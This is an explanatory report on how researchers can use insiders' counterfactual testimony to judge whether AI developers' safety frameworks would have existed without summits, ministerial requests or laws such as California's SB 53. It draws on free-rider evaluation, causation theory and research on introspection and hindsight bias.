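# Asking insiders whether an AI safeguard would have happened anyway

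## Why insiders are asked what would have happened

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted several practices meant to reduce harm. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, pay outsiders to find flaws, and publish policies on when they would stop development. Many of these practices began around the time of an outside event, such as a government summit, a bill or a campaign. Governments, donors and researchers want to know whether the event made any difference, and an obvious way to find out is to ask people close to the decision whether the company would have adopted the practice anyway.

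If a company would have published the same safety policy in the same month without a summit, then the summit did not produce that policy. If the company acted only because of the summit, it may drop the policy once attention fades. The same question arises with SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) acknowledges that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry practice, and then makes such frameworks compulsory. The stated reason is that not every developer reported consistently or sufficiently. The wording fits both a critic's view that the law mostly orders companies to do what they were already doing and a supporter's view that the companies wrote their voluntary frameworks with such laws in mind.

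A *safeguard* is a practice, policy or rule meant to reduce harm from AI systems, such as testing a model before release. *Outside pressure* is any influence from beyond the organization, such as a law or the threat of one, a request from an official, a campaign, press coverage or the wishes of customers. Friendly influence counts too, because advice can change a decision just as a threat can. For example, when Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, issued its first safety policy, it thanked ARC Evals, a group that specialized in testing models for autonomous abilities, for "substantial advice and collaboration".

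An *insider* is a person who took part in the decision or watched it closely. A *counterfactual report* is a person's statement of what would have happened if some actual influence had been absent. For example, an insider might say, "Without the summit we would have published the same policy in the spring." The statement "Everybody was talking about the summit that month" is not a counterfactual report because it describes something that did happen. Statements of motive aren't counterfactual reports either. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* contains a sentence on what "motivated" the company to publish its 2023 policy, but that sentence doesn't establish what Anthropic would have done without the motive.

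### Why researchers cannot simply compare companies

Researchers would rather compare cases than ask people what would have happened. To find out whether a job-training scheme works, they can compare thousands of people who took part with thousands who did not. They can't do this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because there are too few companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that had published a safety framework. With so few cases, the peculiarities of one or two firms can hide any pattern. The leading developers also faced the same summits, draft laws and press coverage at about the same time, so there is no similar company without those pressures to compare them with.

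The first companies to sign a pledge may well be those with the least to change, so comparing them with later signers may not show what the pledge itself changed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight pledges they had made to the US government. It split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of them. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to act, so the paper does not attribute the gap to the early signers' head start. Its hypothesis is that their business practices suited the pledges better.

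The scores also have no baseline from before the pledge. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but Wang and colleagues remarked that market forces clearly reward such reporting. All 16 also earned an equally weighted point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium founded by a US federal agency. No company could have joined that consortium if the government had not created it, but that doesn't show that the pledge led them to join.

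Secrecy adds to the problem. The companies scored poorly on protecting model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief would want to copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues' results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no other company above two thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.) But a zero means only that the search found no sufficient public document, and a company with good security may have good reasons not to describe it.

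Outsiders who cannot see what a company does are even less likely to see why. Anthropic (2023) announced that its board had formally approved its safety policy and would have to approve any change. The announcement does not cover which arguments persuaded the board, or what the directors would have done in a less eventful year. Only people who were there, or who heard from people who were, can offer evidence on those questions.

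Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories supply the missing data themselves by publishing a report, perhaps six months after a pledge, to clarify whether they changed their conduct "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments". Such a report would be useful, but it would still depend on insiders' testimony about what their company would have done without the pledge.

### Who answers, and in what form

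Current and former lab staff are the natural people to start with. They include executives, board members, the researchers who run safety tests and the policy specialists who talk to governments. Officials are the ministers, legislators and civil servants who requested a safeguard, negotiated it or drafted the rule. For example, as UK Technology Secretary in 2023, Michelle Donelan asked companies to publish their safety policies.

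Advocates work outside both companies and government, so they count as insiders only if they dealt closely with the decision. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists three advocacy groups as the source of the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Their staff were well placed to watch the law take shape. They may or may not have known what was happening inside the companies, so a researcher should ask them about the law and the companies separately. All these respondents also have something to gain from one answer or the other.

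Insiders' accounts reach the public in several forms. In a research interview, the interviewer can promise anonymity, follow up on vague replies and compare the answers with documents. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an index that ranks technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read the index's internal papers and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. In a survey, many people answer the same questions, so a researcher can count the answers. Counting helps less than usual here because only a few people may know how a company reached a particular decision, and their colleagues' guesses add little.

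Press statements are the most common form of insider testimony and the least probing. For the first anniversary of the White House pledges, as Wang and colleagues recount, a reporter for MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each pledge, and six replied briefly. The reporter's question did not cover what they would have done without the pledges. People also volunteer statements after a success. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, as "incredibly proud" of her group's work on SB 53, which reveals little about what she thinks the law changed.

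Witnesses who give evidence under oath to a court or legislature can be punished for lying. Other official-looking documents are easy to mistake for sworn evidence. For example, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) sets out the company's approach to catastrophic risk for a US Senate forum. A prepared statement like this belongs with press statements unless it was given under oath.

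California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they carry out and comply with their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claims compliance therefore takes a legal risk, but the rule would be much harder to apply to a false claim that the company would have written the framework anyway.

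### Frontier safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The example throughout this report is the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), the developer defines thresholds of high-risk capability, and a system that reaches one triggers specific risk assessments and protective measures. Companies use various names for these documents, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework", and the term in SB 53 is "frontier AI framework".

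Frameworks suit the purpose because companies have written the same kind of document on their own initiative, at a minister's request, under an international pledge and under a legal duty. The documents also have dates.

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, for early signs of dangerous capability. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. The company committed itself to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements.

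- 27 October 2023: Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published their safety policies, following a request that, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the Technology Secretary had made the month before. The request covered nine areas, as the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records, and one of them was "responsible capability scaling", in essence a frontier safety framework.

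- 1–2 November 2023: The UK held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union encouraged transparency about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities. On the second day, according to the summary that the UK Government published, a number of countries and the developers agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release.

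- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published a first version of its own framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each has a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below once protective measures were in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below.

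- 21 May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed a set of voluntary commitments. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertook to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to refrain from developing or deploying a model if they could not keep it below them, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* attached a proviso to the duty to publish: "Unless they have already done so".

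- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, its protective measures and its use of outside assessors. The duty falls on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the preceding year. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation of the developer's own framework.

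- February 2026: Anthropic issued a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. An earlier revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

The order of events is weak evidence of whether outside pressure led to these policies, because companies can act before pressure they expect and can finish work after an event that they began before it. Anthropic's policy came out more than six weeks before the Bletchley summit, but in the same month as the Technology Secretary's request and two months after the White House pledges. OpenAI's framework came out about six weeks after the summit, but OpenAI (2023) had mentioned on 26 October, before the summit opened, that it was developing one.

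### Three questions to put to any answer

The researcher therefore has to rely on what people say, and the strength of that evidence depends on three things. The first is whether the person knows why the decision was made. A scientist who designed the tests in a framework may not know why the board approved it when it did. A director who attended the meeting knows what the board discussed, but still has to infer what it would have decided if no summit had been scheduled.

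Insiders with a sound view of whether a safeguard would have happened anyway may not share it. They may have a reputation, an employer or a cause to protect, and may be bound by confidentiality. They can also slant an answer without lying, by choosing which of several true reasons to mention.

No record shows what would have happened without the summit, but claims about that usually rest on claims about what did happen, which can be checked against records such as drafts, budget lines and dated emails. Suppose a former OpenAI employee says that the company was already working on its framework before the summit and would have published it anyway. The October document supports the first claim. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because OpenAI wrote it as an update for the summit.

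## What "would have done it anyway" can mean

An employee who says OpenAI would have published its framework anyway could mean that the same document would have come out in the same month, or a weaker one a year later. The employee could be picturing 2023 without the Bletchley summit but with every other pressure still in place, or a 2023 in which no government cared about AI. Two insiders who agree on all the facts can give opposite answers because they interpret the question differently.

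The claim "would have done it anyway" has a definite meaning only when the interviewer specifies which version of the safeguard counts, by what date it must exist, how long it must last, which pressure to imagine removed, and which other pressures remain.

### Version, date and duration

Evaluators of energy-saving programmes have worked on this problem for decades. A utility pays customers part of the cost of efficient equipment, and its regulator wants to know how many of them were *free riders*, who would have bought the equipment without the payment. *Estimating Net Savings* (Violette and Rathbun, 2017), a guide for the US Department of Energy, distinguishes three kinds. Total free riders would have done the same thing at the same time, partial free riders would have bought fewer units or less efficient ones, and deferred free riders would have acted after the programme ended. The guide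 advises evaluators to ask about efficiency, quantity and timing.

A lab employee who says "anyway" could mean any of these. A company that would have published a policy without capability thresholds resembles a partial free rider, and one that would have published the same policy a year later resembles a deferred free rider.

The interviewer can also define the safeguard too precisely. If "the safeguard" means the document word for word, almost any influence made a difference, because one call from an official can change a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. If "the death" means a death at exactly that moment and in that manner, the victim's dinner counts as one of its causes. An interviewer does better to define the safeguard by the features that affect harm,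 such as its thresholds and its commitment to hold back a dangerous model, than by its wording.

The same entry recounts an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. A summit can likewise bring forward or delay a policy that the company would have adopted anyway. A company with a finished policy in September might hold it back to announce it at a summit in November. Without the summit, that company would have been *more* likely to have a published policy by 1 October.

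How long the safeguard lasts affects how much the pressure achieved. When a programme brings a purchase forward, Violette and Rathbun want evaluators to calculate the savings over the equipment's life rather than in its first year. If a minister's request moves a policy from June 2024 to October 2023, the gain is only eight months of that policy, unless the request also made it stronger or harder to withdraw than the later one would have been. Companies also revise their policies, as Anthropic did when it issued a rewritten version in February 2026, so anyone asking whether a policy would have lasted must specify how much of the original has to survive.

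### Which pressure goes and which stay

An effect is a comparison between two courses of action. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. "The effect of the summit" is also incomplete until someone says what the summit is being compared with. The UK's Technology Secretary might have held the summit without asking companies for their policies, the UK might have held no summit, or no government might have taken an interest in frontier AI that year. A manager asked whether a safeguard would have happened anyway could reasonably give a different answer for each alternative.

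Epidemiologists disagree about whether one must also specify *how* the cause is removed. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts Hernán and Taubman's argument that it makes no sense to say how many deaths obesity causes without naming a specific way of reducing it, because exercise and liposuction may affect mortality differently even if they bring a person to the same weight. In *Does water kill?*, Hernán (2016) calls the general requirement consistency and discusses it as a condition for interpreting a number as a causal effect. The blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) rejects this argument, holding that "had A been true" has a definite meaning no matter how someone makes A true, and that the side effects of the method are a separate problem for whoever estimates the effect.

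An interviewer doesn't have to settle the dispute, since both sides accept that the way a change comes about can have side effects. A manager who tries to imagine October 2023 without the request will probably imagine some reason for its absence. If the reason is that the minister was too busy, little else changes. But if she had concluded that AI was safe, the company would also expect less regulation, and the manager would be imagining away two pressures instead of one. The interviewer should therefore specify the smaller change, in which the minister simply never makes the request.

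That advice fits a rule from the philosopher David Lewis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On his standard reading of "if it had not happened", the past stays as it was until the change, or just before it. So when we imagine that a summit had not happened, we assume people were still worried about AI. This rules out the reply "If there had been no summit, that would have been because nobody was worried about AI, and then we wouldn't have written a policy either", which reasons backwards from the missing summit to its causes. Lewis called this backtracking.

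Earlier pressures also remain in the imagined scenario, which can make a safeguard look more spontaneous than it was. Violette and Rathbun note that some of today's free riders might never have had the chance to buy efficient equipment if earlier programmes had not changed the market. Evaluators who study a single year normally ignore those earlier programmes, although a broader policy review might include them. Similarly, a manager might say in 2026 that her company would have kept its framework without SB 53 because every serious developer now has one. She could be right about SB 53, but the summits of 2023 and 2024 may have helped create that norm. To learn about the effect of all outside pressure, the interviewer has to ask her to imagine that none of it had existed.

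### The question as a probability

With all five things fixed, the question reads:

> What is the probability that organization O adopts safeguard S, at strength s or more, by date t, and keeps it for at least period d, if pressure P is absent and the other pressures remain?

In symbols, with R for the other pressures:

> A = Pr(O adopts S at strength ≥ s by t and keeps it for ≥ d, if P were absent and R unchanged)

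A is the "anyway" probability. It is not the adoption rate among companies that faced no pressure, because those companies may differ in other ways. For example, they may have been too small for a minister to contact.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines a quantity closely related to A. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both the cause and the outcome occurred. One minus that figure is the probability that the outcome would have occurred anyway. The condition that both occurred matters here because researchers mostly ask insiders about safeguards that exist.

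Suppose a certain kind of company has an 80% chance of adopting a policy if a minister asks for it and a 40% chance if nobody asks. The minister asks 100 such companies, without favouring the willing ones, and 80 adopt. If a request never deters a company, all 40 that would have adopted unasked are among those 80. The anyway probability for a company that adopted is then 40/80, or 0.5, not 0.4. If requests do deter some companies, up to 20 of the 40 could be among those that refused, so the anyway probability could be as low as 20/80, or 0.25.

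A dozen companies are too few to measure those two rates. But the example shows why an insider's estimate should take into account that the company adopted the safeguard, which is some evidence that it was willing. An insider who instead recalls the odds as they looked before the request is answering a different question, and will often give a lower number.

### One manager, two honest answers

A hypothetical manager works at a company that published its safety policy on 27 October 2023, after the Technology Secretary's request. An interviewer asks her to imagine that the minister never made the request but everything else, including the summit, went ahead. The interviewer first asks how likely the company would have been to publish some safety policy within two years. She says 0.9, because the company's lawyers and largest customers already wanted one. The interviewer then asks how likely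 the company would have been to publish a policy by the end of November 2023 with thresholds and commitments at least as strong as those in the actual policy. She says 0.2, because the board had not planned to discuss the subject until spring.

A press officer could accurately quote her first answer to show that the company needed no prompting, and a campaigner could just as accurately quote her second to show that the request worked.

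Her answer to a third question connects the two numbers. She gives a probability of 0.5 for a policy of the same strength at *any* time within two years. Her three answers divide the possibilities as follows.

| Without the request, the company would have published | Probability | Nearest term in programme evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A policy at least as strong, by the end of November 2023 | 0.2 | Total free rider |
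| A policy at least as strong, but later | 0.3 | Deferred free rider |
| Only a weaker policy within two years | 0.4 | Partial free rider |
| No policy within two years | 0.1 | Not a free rider |

On these figures, the request probably affected the policy's strength and date much more than whether the company had a policy at all. The answers can also be checked for consistency, because the chance of a strong policy by November can't exceed the chance of a strong policy within two years, which can't exceed the chance of any policy within two years. A manager whose numbers break this order has misunderstood a question or is guessing.

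### Motives, justifications and public reasons

When interviewers ask whether a company would have acted anyway, people often explain why it acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses a tax on sugary drinks to distinguish two kinds of reason. Reducing child obesity is a reason in favour of the tax and may justify it. But the government may have passed the tax partly because some of its members owned shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, which is a motive but doesn't justify the tax. The government will presumably mention only obesity in public.

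None of these three reasons shows whether the government would have passed the tax if its members had owned no such shares. If concern about obesity was enough to win the vote, the tax would have passed anyway, even though the shares were a real motive. If the vote was close, the tax may have passed only because of the shares.

The same is true of frameworks. A manager who says "we did it because we care about safety" may be reporting her motive truthfully, but the company may have cared just as much a year earlier and published nothing until a minister asked. Executives may also have published a framework mainly to look good at the summit, but would have published one without the summit because a customer required a policy. "It was the right thing to do" is an equally good justification whether or not the company needed pushing, and a press release adds only what the company chose to mention.

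The philosophers' entry also allows for reasons that explain an action without motivating anyone. For example, a minister's request might put a safety policy on the October agenda, and every director might vote for it on its merits. The directors would not mention the minister if asked for their motives, but without her request they would not have voted that month.

Organizations complicate the question further because their decisions involve several people. Suppose a board of seven approves a policy by five votes to two, and the summit persuaded two of the five. The other three can truthfully say that the summit had nothing to do with their votes, but without it the policy would have failed by three votes to four. If the vote had been six to one, with the same two directors persuaded by the summit, the policy would have passed four to three without it. The counterfactual answer can therefore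 be opposite in two cases where the motives are much the same.

### Drafts, expected laws and backup pressures

Suppose the company had a draft before the pressure began. Under Lewis's rule, the draft stays in the imagined history, and we ask what the company would have done with it. A draft raises the probability of adoption but doesn't bring it to 1, because a company can shelve a draft or remove the burdensome commitments before publishing it. Peters and McRae's *Free-Ridership Measurement Is Out of Sync with Program Logic* criticizes energy evaluators for a similar mistake. They commonly score a customer who says "I would have done it anyway" as a 100% free rider, as if everyone carried out their intentions. The paper cites a review of 422 studies in which the correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53, so intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Companies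 may carry out their intentions more reliably than individuals because they have budgets and deadlines, or less reliably because several people have to agree.

The draft may be a product of the pressure. If staff started writing it when they heard a summit was coming, imagining the summit cancelled on its opening day leaves the draft in place and gives the company too much credit. The imagined change has to come before anyone at the company expected a summit.

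Expectation matters even more when a law never passes. Suppose a legislator introduces a bill in January to make frameworks compulsory, a company publishes one in March to be ready, and the bill fails in August. "Would you have published without the law?" is a useless question, because there was no law. The company was responding to the threat of one, so the interviewer should ask what it would have done if nobody had introduced the bill. Similarly, the governor's signature on SB 53 in September 2025 cannot have produced the frameworks of 2023, but an expectation in 2023 that such a law was coming might have. How long a framework lasts matters too, since a company that adopted one only to prepare for a law may quietly drop it once the bill fails.

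Sometimes either of two pressures would have been enough on its own. Suppose a minister asks a company for a policy and a large customer makes one a condition of its contract. An insider asked about each in turn would truthfully say both times that the company would have acted anyway. A reader may conclude from the two answers that outside pressure achieved nothing, but the company would have done nothing if it had faced neither pressure. Courts face the same situation when two people each do enough to cause a harm, and they hold both liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

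The remedy is to ask what would have happened without the pressures together, as well as without each one. Three pressures give seven combinations to remove, which is too many for most interviews, but asking about each one alone and then all three will catch the simplest cases. The answers will still be the same whether any one pressure would have been enough or any two were needed.

There may also be a second pressure that would have led to the safeguard if the first had not. In a standard example from the philosophy of causation, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire because she sees the first shoot. The first assassin killed the dictator, but he would have died anyway. Similarly, a customer might plan to demand a policy in December, then drop the idea because the company publishes one in October at a minister's request. The request produced the policy, but the company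 would have had one by the new year anyway. A historian tracing how the policy came about needs to know about the request, while a donor deciding whether to pay for another campaign should care more that the company would have had a policy anyway, and about whether a two-month delay would have mattered.

### What a score of 75% means

Evaluators often give a participant a partial score, which is easy to misread. Peters and McRae describe a customer who installed one efficient 10-horsepower motor and whom an evaluator scored as a 75% free rider. Evaluators are meant to imagine hundreds of customers just like this one, of whom three-quarters would have installed the same motor without the programme and a quarter installed it because of the programme. The score doesn't mean that the customer would otherwise have bought a 7.5-horsepower efficient motor and a 2.5-horsepower standard one.

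An anyway probability of 0.75 for a safety policy means a 75% chance that the company would have published the policy without the pressure, not that it would have written three-quarters of it. If six companies each had that probability, one would expect four or five of them to have published anyway. The *but-for share*, the share of cases in which the action would not have happened without the influence, would be about a quarter.

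Peters and McRae make an exception for customers who install several units, since someone who bought many efficient light fittings might well have bought some of them without the programme. Some AI safeguards also come in units. A company that tests eight models before release might have tested six of them anyway, or it might have had a 75% chance of testing all eight and a 25% chance of testing none. The expected number is six in both cases, but only in the second might the company have released every model untested. The interviewer therefore has to ask how many models the company would have tested, as well as how likely it was to test any. Similarly, the manager's 0.4 is the probability that the company would have published only a weaker policy, so the interviewer has to ask separately how much weaker it would have been.

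Even a well-specified probability can reflect either chance or a lack of information. Lewis allowed for chance events, where the outcome would have been less likely without the cause but still possible. A manager may say 0.5 because the board was evenly split and could have gone either way, or because she never saw the board papers and doesn't know how the directors were leaning. An interviewer should ask her which she means, because a director's testimony could greatly change an estimate based on missing information but might not change one based on chance.

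## Can insiders know what their organization would have done?

A director's testimony improves on an outsider's guess only if she knows something that the outsider doesn't. The usual case for thinking that she does has five parts:

- She was present when the company made the decision.
- She noticed what moved it.
- She remembers what she noticed.
- She can work out what the company would have done without one of the influences.
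- Her view of the decision represents the organization's.

A director can fail on any of these even if she answers honestly. Presence is the easiest to check, because calendars and minutes record it, but she may have attended the meeting that approved the policy and missed the phone call that settled the matter a week earlier. The other four are harder to check, and a person who fails on them may feel no doubt.

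### Noticing what moved the decision

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known challenge to people's knowledge of their own reasons, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, they work out which causes sound plausible, and this feels to them like looking inward.

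One of their experiments comes very close to asking people whether something would have happened anyway. They gave 152 psychology students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman accidentally lets her baby drown while washing her. One group read the full passage. Other groups read it without the description of the baby's messy crib, without the description of the baby herself, or without both. All the students rated the passage's emotional impact. The researchers then showed them both descriptions and asked how each had affected that impact, or would have affected it if their version had left the description out.

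Neither description made a detectable difference. The average ratings with and without each one differed by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib were sure it had increased the story's impact, and two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby thought it had had some effect. Students who had not read the descriptions predicted much the same effects, and were just as wrong. All the students could report how the story made them feel, but not how they would have felt without one part of it. An interviewer who asks a lab employee what would have happened without the summit is asking for that second kind of report.

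People also overlook influences that do matter. Nisbett and Wilson ran a study under the guise of a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

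Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to overlook certain kinds of causes: the order in which they encountered things, the surrounding context, events that failed to happen, and causes that seem too small for their effects. Such causes are common in company decisions. A summit on AI safety sounds like a good reason to publish a safety policy, so an insider may credit it even if it changed nothing. The insider may overlook a two-line email from an official, or the fact that the policy happened to come up early in a board meeting, before the directors were tired, because both seem too minor to influence a large company.

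Insiders may also miss the influence of other companies. Nisbett and Wilson recount experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Latané and Darley asked their subjects about this in every way they could think of, but the subjects kept denying that the other people had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some subjects may not have wanted to admit it. But a manager could likewise be sincere and wrong when she denies that her company wrote a framework because its rivals had one.

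Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared people's accounts of their own judgments with guesses by people who had made no such judgment. Women read the file of a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced them. A separate group, the observers, answered general questions without seeing the file, such as how much a person's good looks would affect their liking for her.

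| Quality rated | Correlation between readers' reports and the details' true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, presumably because everybody knows that good credentials make a person seem intelligent. The observers knew it too, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Both groups were wrong about the other three qualities in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess based on a general description of the situation.

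The same standard can apply to a lab employee. If she and a well-informed journalist give the same answer for the same reasons, the answer may be right, but her presence at the lab added nothing to it. The table also gives a reason for caution when colleagues agree. Five employees may tell the same story only because they share a theory of why companies publish safety policies.

### When people do report their reasons accurately

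The psychologists Smith and Miller objected in a 1978 reply that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their thesis in a way that no evidence could refute, and that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

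Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' Access to Cognitive Processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of past research was selective and that their new data did not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects guess what an experimenter expects. A student who reads a paragraph about a crib and is then asked how it affected her may well assume that it had some effect. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded this problem with that study. They had also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

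The attack's fame also exceeds the research behind it. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) described it as perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet could find no empirical research program that continued it. Philosophers are still arguing over the stocking experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that it is properly about the process of deciding, and that critics have wrongly tested people on the psychological causes of that process. This defense may work, but it doesn't help an interviewer who wants to know about outside pressure, because she is asking about causes.

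Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they paid attention to at the time, provided that someone asks about it specifically and soon. Errors arise, they said, when people have to infer something they never paid attention to. Under good conditions, the reports can be excellent. In one card-sorting experiment they cite, people put the card where they had just said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

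An older experiment illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They then typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning, and those who had earlier seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people were unaware of what had influenced them. Ericsson and Simon pointed to a seldom-cited detail, that everyone who described the solution as coming in more than one step, rather than all at once, did report the hint.

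Most company decisions go through steps such as a written proposal, a lawyer's comments, a committee debate and a board vote, so insiders have attended to far more than a shopper choosing stockings. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people describe their reasons fairly well when they have learned explicit rules for deciding, as admissions officers and stockbrokers have. Insiders at a company whose framework ties a capability threshold to a set of protective measures can probably explain quite reliably why it delayed a particular model, but the company's original decision to write a framework followed no such rule.

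The delay, however, is a much bigger problem than in the laboratory. Psychologists usually ask their questions within minutes, and Ericsson and Simon thought even some of those gaps were too long. An interviewer who asks in 2026 about October 2023 is asking after almost three years.

The two sides hardly disagree about the counterfactual question. Ericsson and Simon, the most prominent defenders of verbal reports, explained failures like those in the *Rabbit, Run* study partly by the kind of question asked. They argued that questions about how people would have reacted under different conditions "can never tap" their memories, because the information was never there. "Would you have done it anyway?" is such a question, so an insider can only infer the answer, and the quality of that inference depends on the facts and assumptions behind it.

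### Remembering how likely it looked

Some of those facts concern how things looked before the decision, and insiders' judgments about them are prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it had been more likely than one did or would have thought beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiments on this bias. In his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003, he gave people accounts of events and told some of them how the events had ended.

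The essay *Hindsight bias* describes a task about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Five groups of students read the same account. Four of the groups each heard that a different outcome had occurred: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. The fifth group heard no outcome. Each student then estimated the probability they would have given to each of the four outcomes beforehand.

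Fischhoff found that people who believed a report that an event had happened rated the event as more likely in retrospect, whether or not the report was true and however likely the event had been. The report also changed which facts about the event seemed relevant. People were largely unaware of these effects, so they overestimated both what they would have known without the report and what others had known without it.

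Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. In 2021, Chen and colleagues successfully replicated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants. The other two attempts failed, and one of them, a preregistered 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, suggested that the original experiment has low replicability. Three attempts at one paper are too few to judge the whole field, but they are a reason to treat the bias as a risk in any given interview rather than a fixed amount that an analyst can subtract.

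Knowing the outcome may distort an insider's judgment more by changing which facts seem relevant than by changing how likely the outcome seems. Suppose a company's staff proposed a safety policy in March, May and August 2023, and managers ignored all three proposals. The company published a policy in October, after the minister's request. An employee looking back may see the August proposal as the start of that policy and forget that in September it looked like the third failure in a row.

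But some upward revision is correct. In the earlier example of 100 companies, learning that a company had adopted the policy raised the figure from 0.4 to 0.5. A manager who estimated 0.4 beforehand and says 0.5 now may have reasoned well. If she says 0.8 and believes she thought so all along, hindsight bias is a more likely explanation.

Hindsight can also lead insiders to overstate the effect of outside pressure. A manager who remembers the minister's request and the policy as one story may feel that the policy was inevitable once the minister had asked, and will then give the minister too much credit. The interviewer can't tell whether the manager is overstating or understating the minister's influence without finding out what seems inevitable to her.

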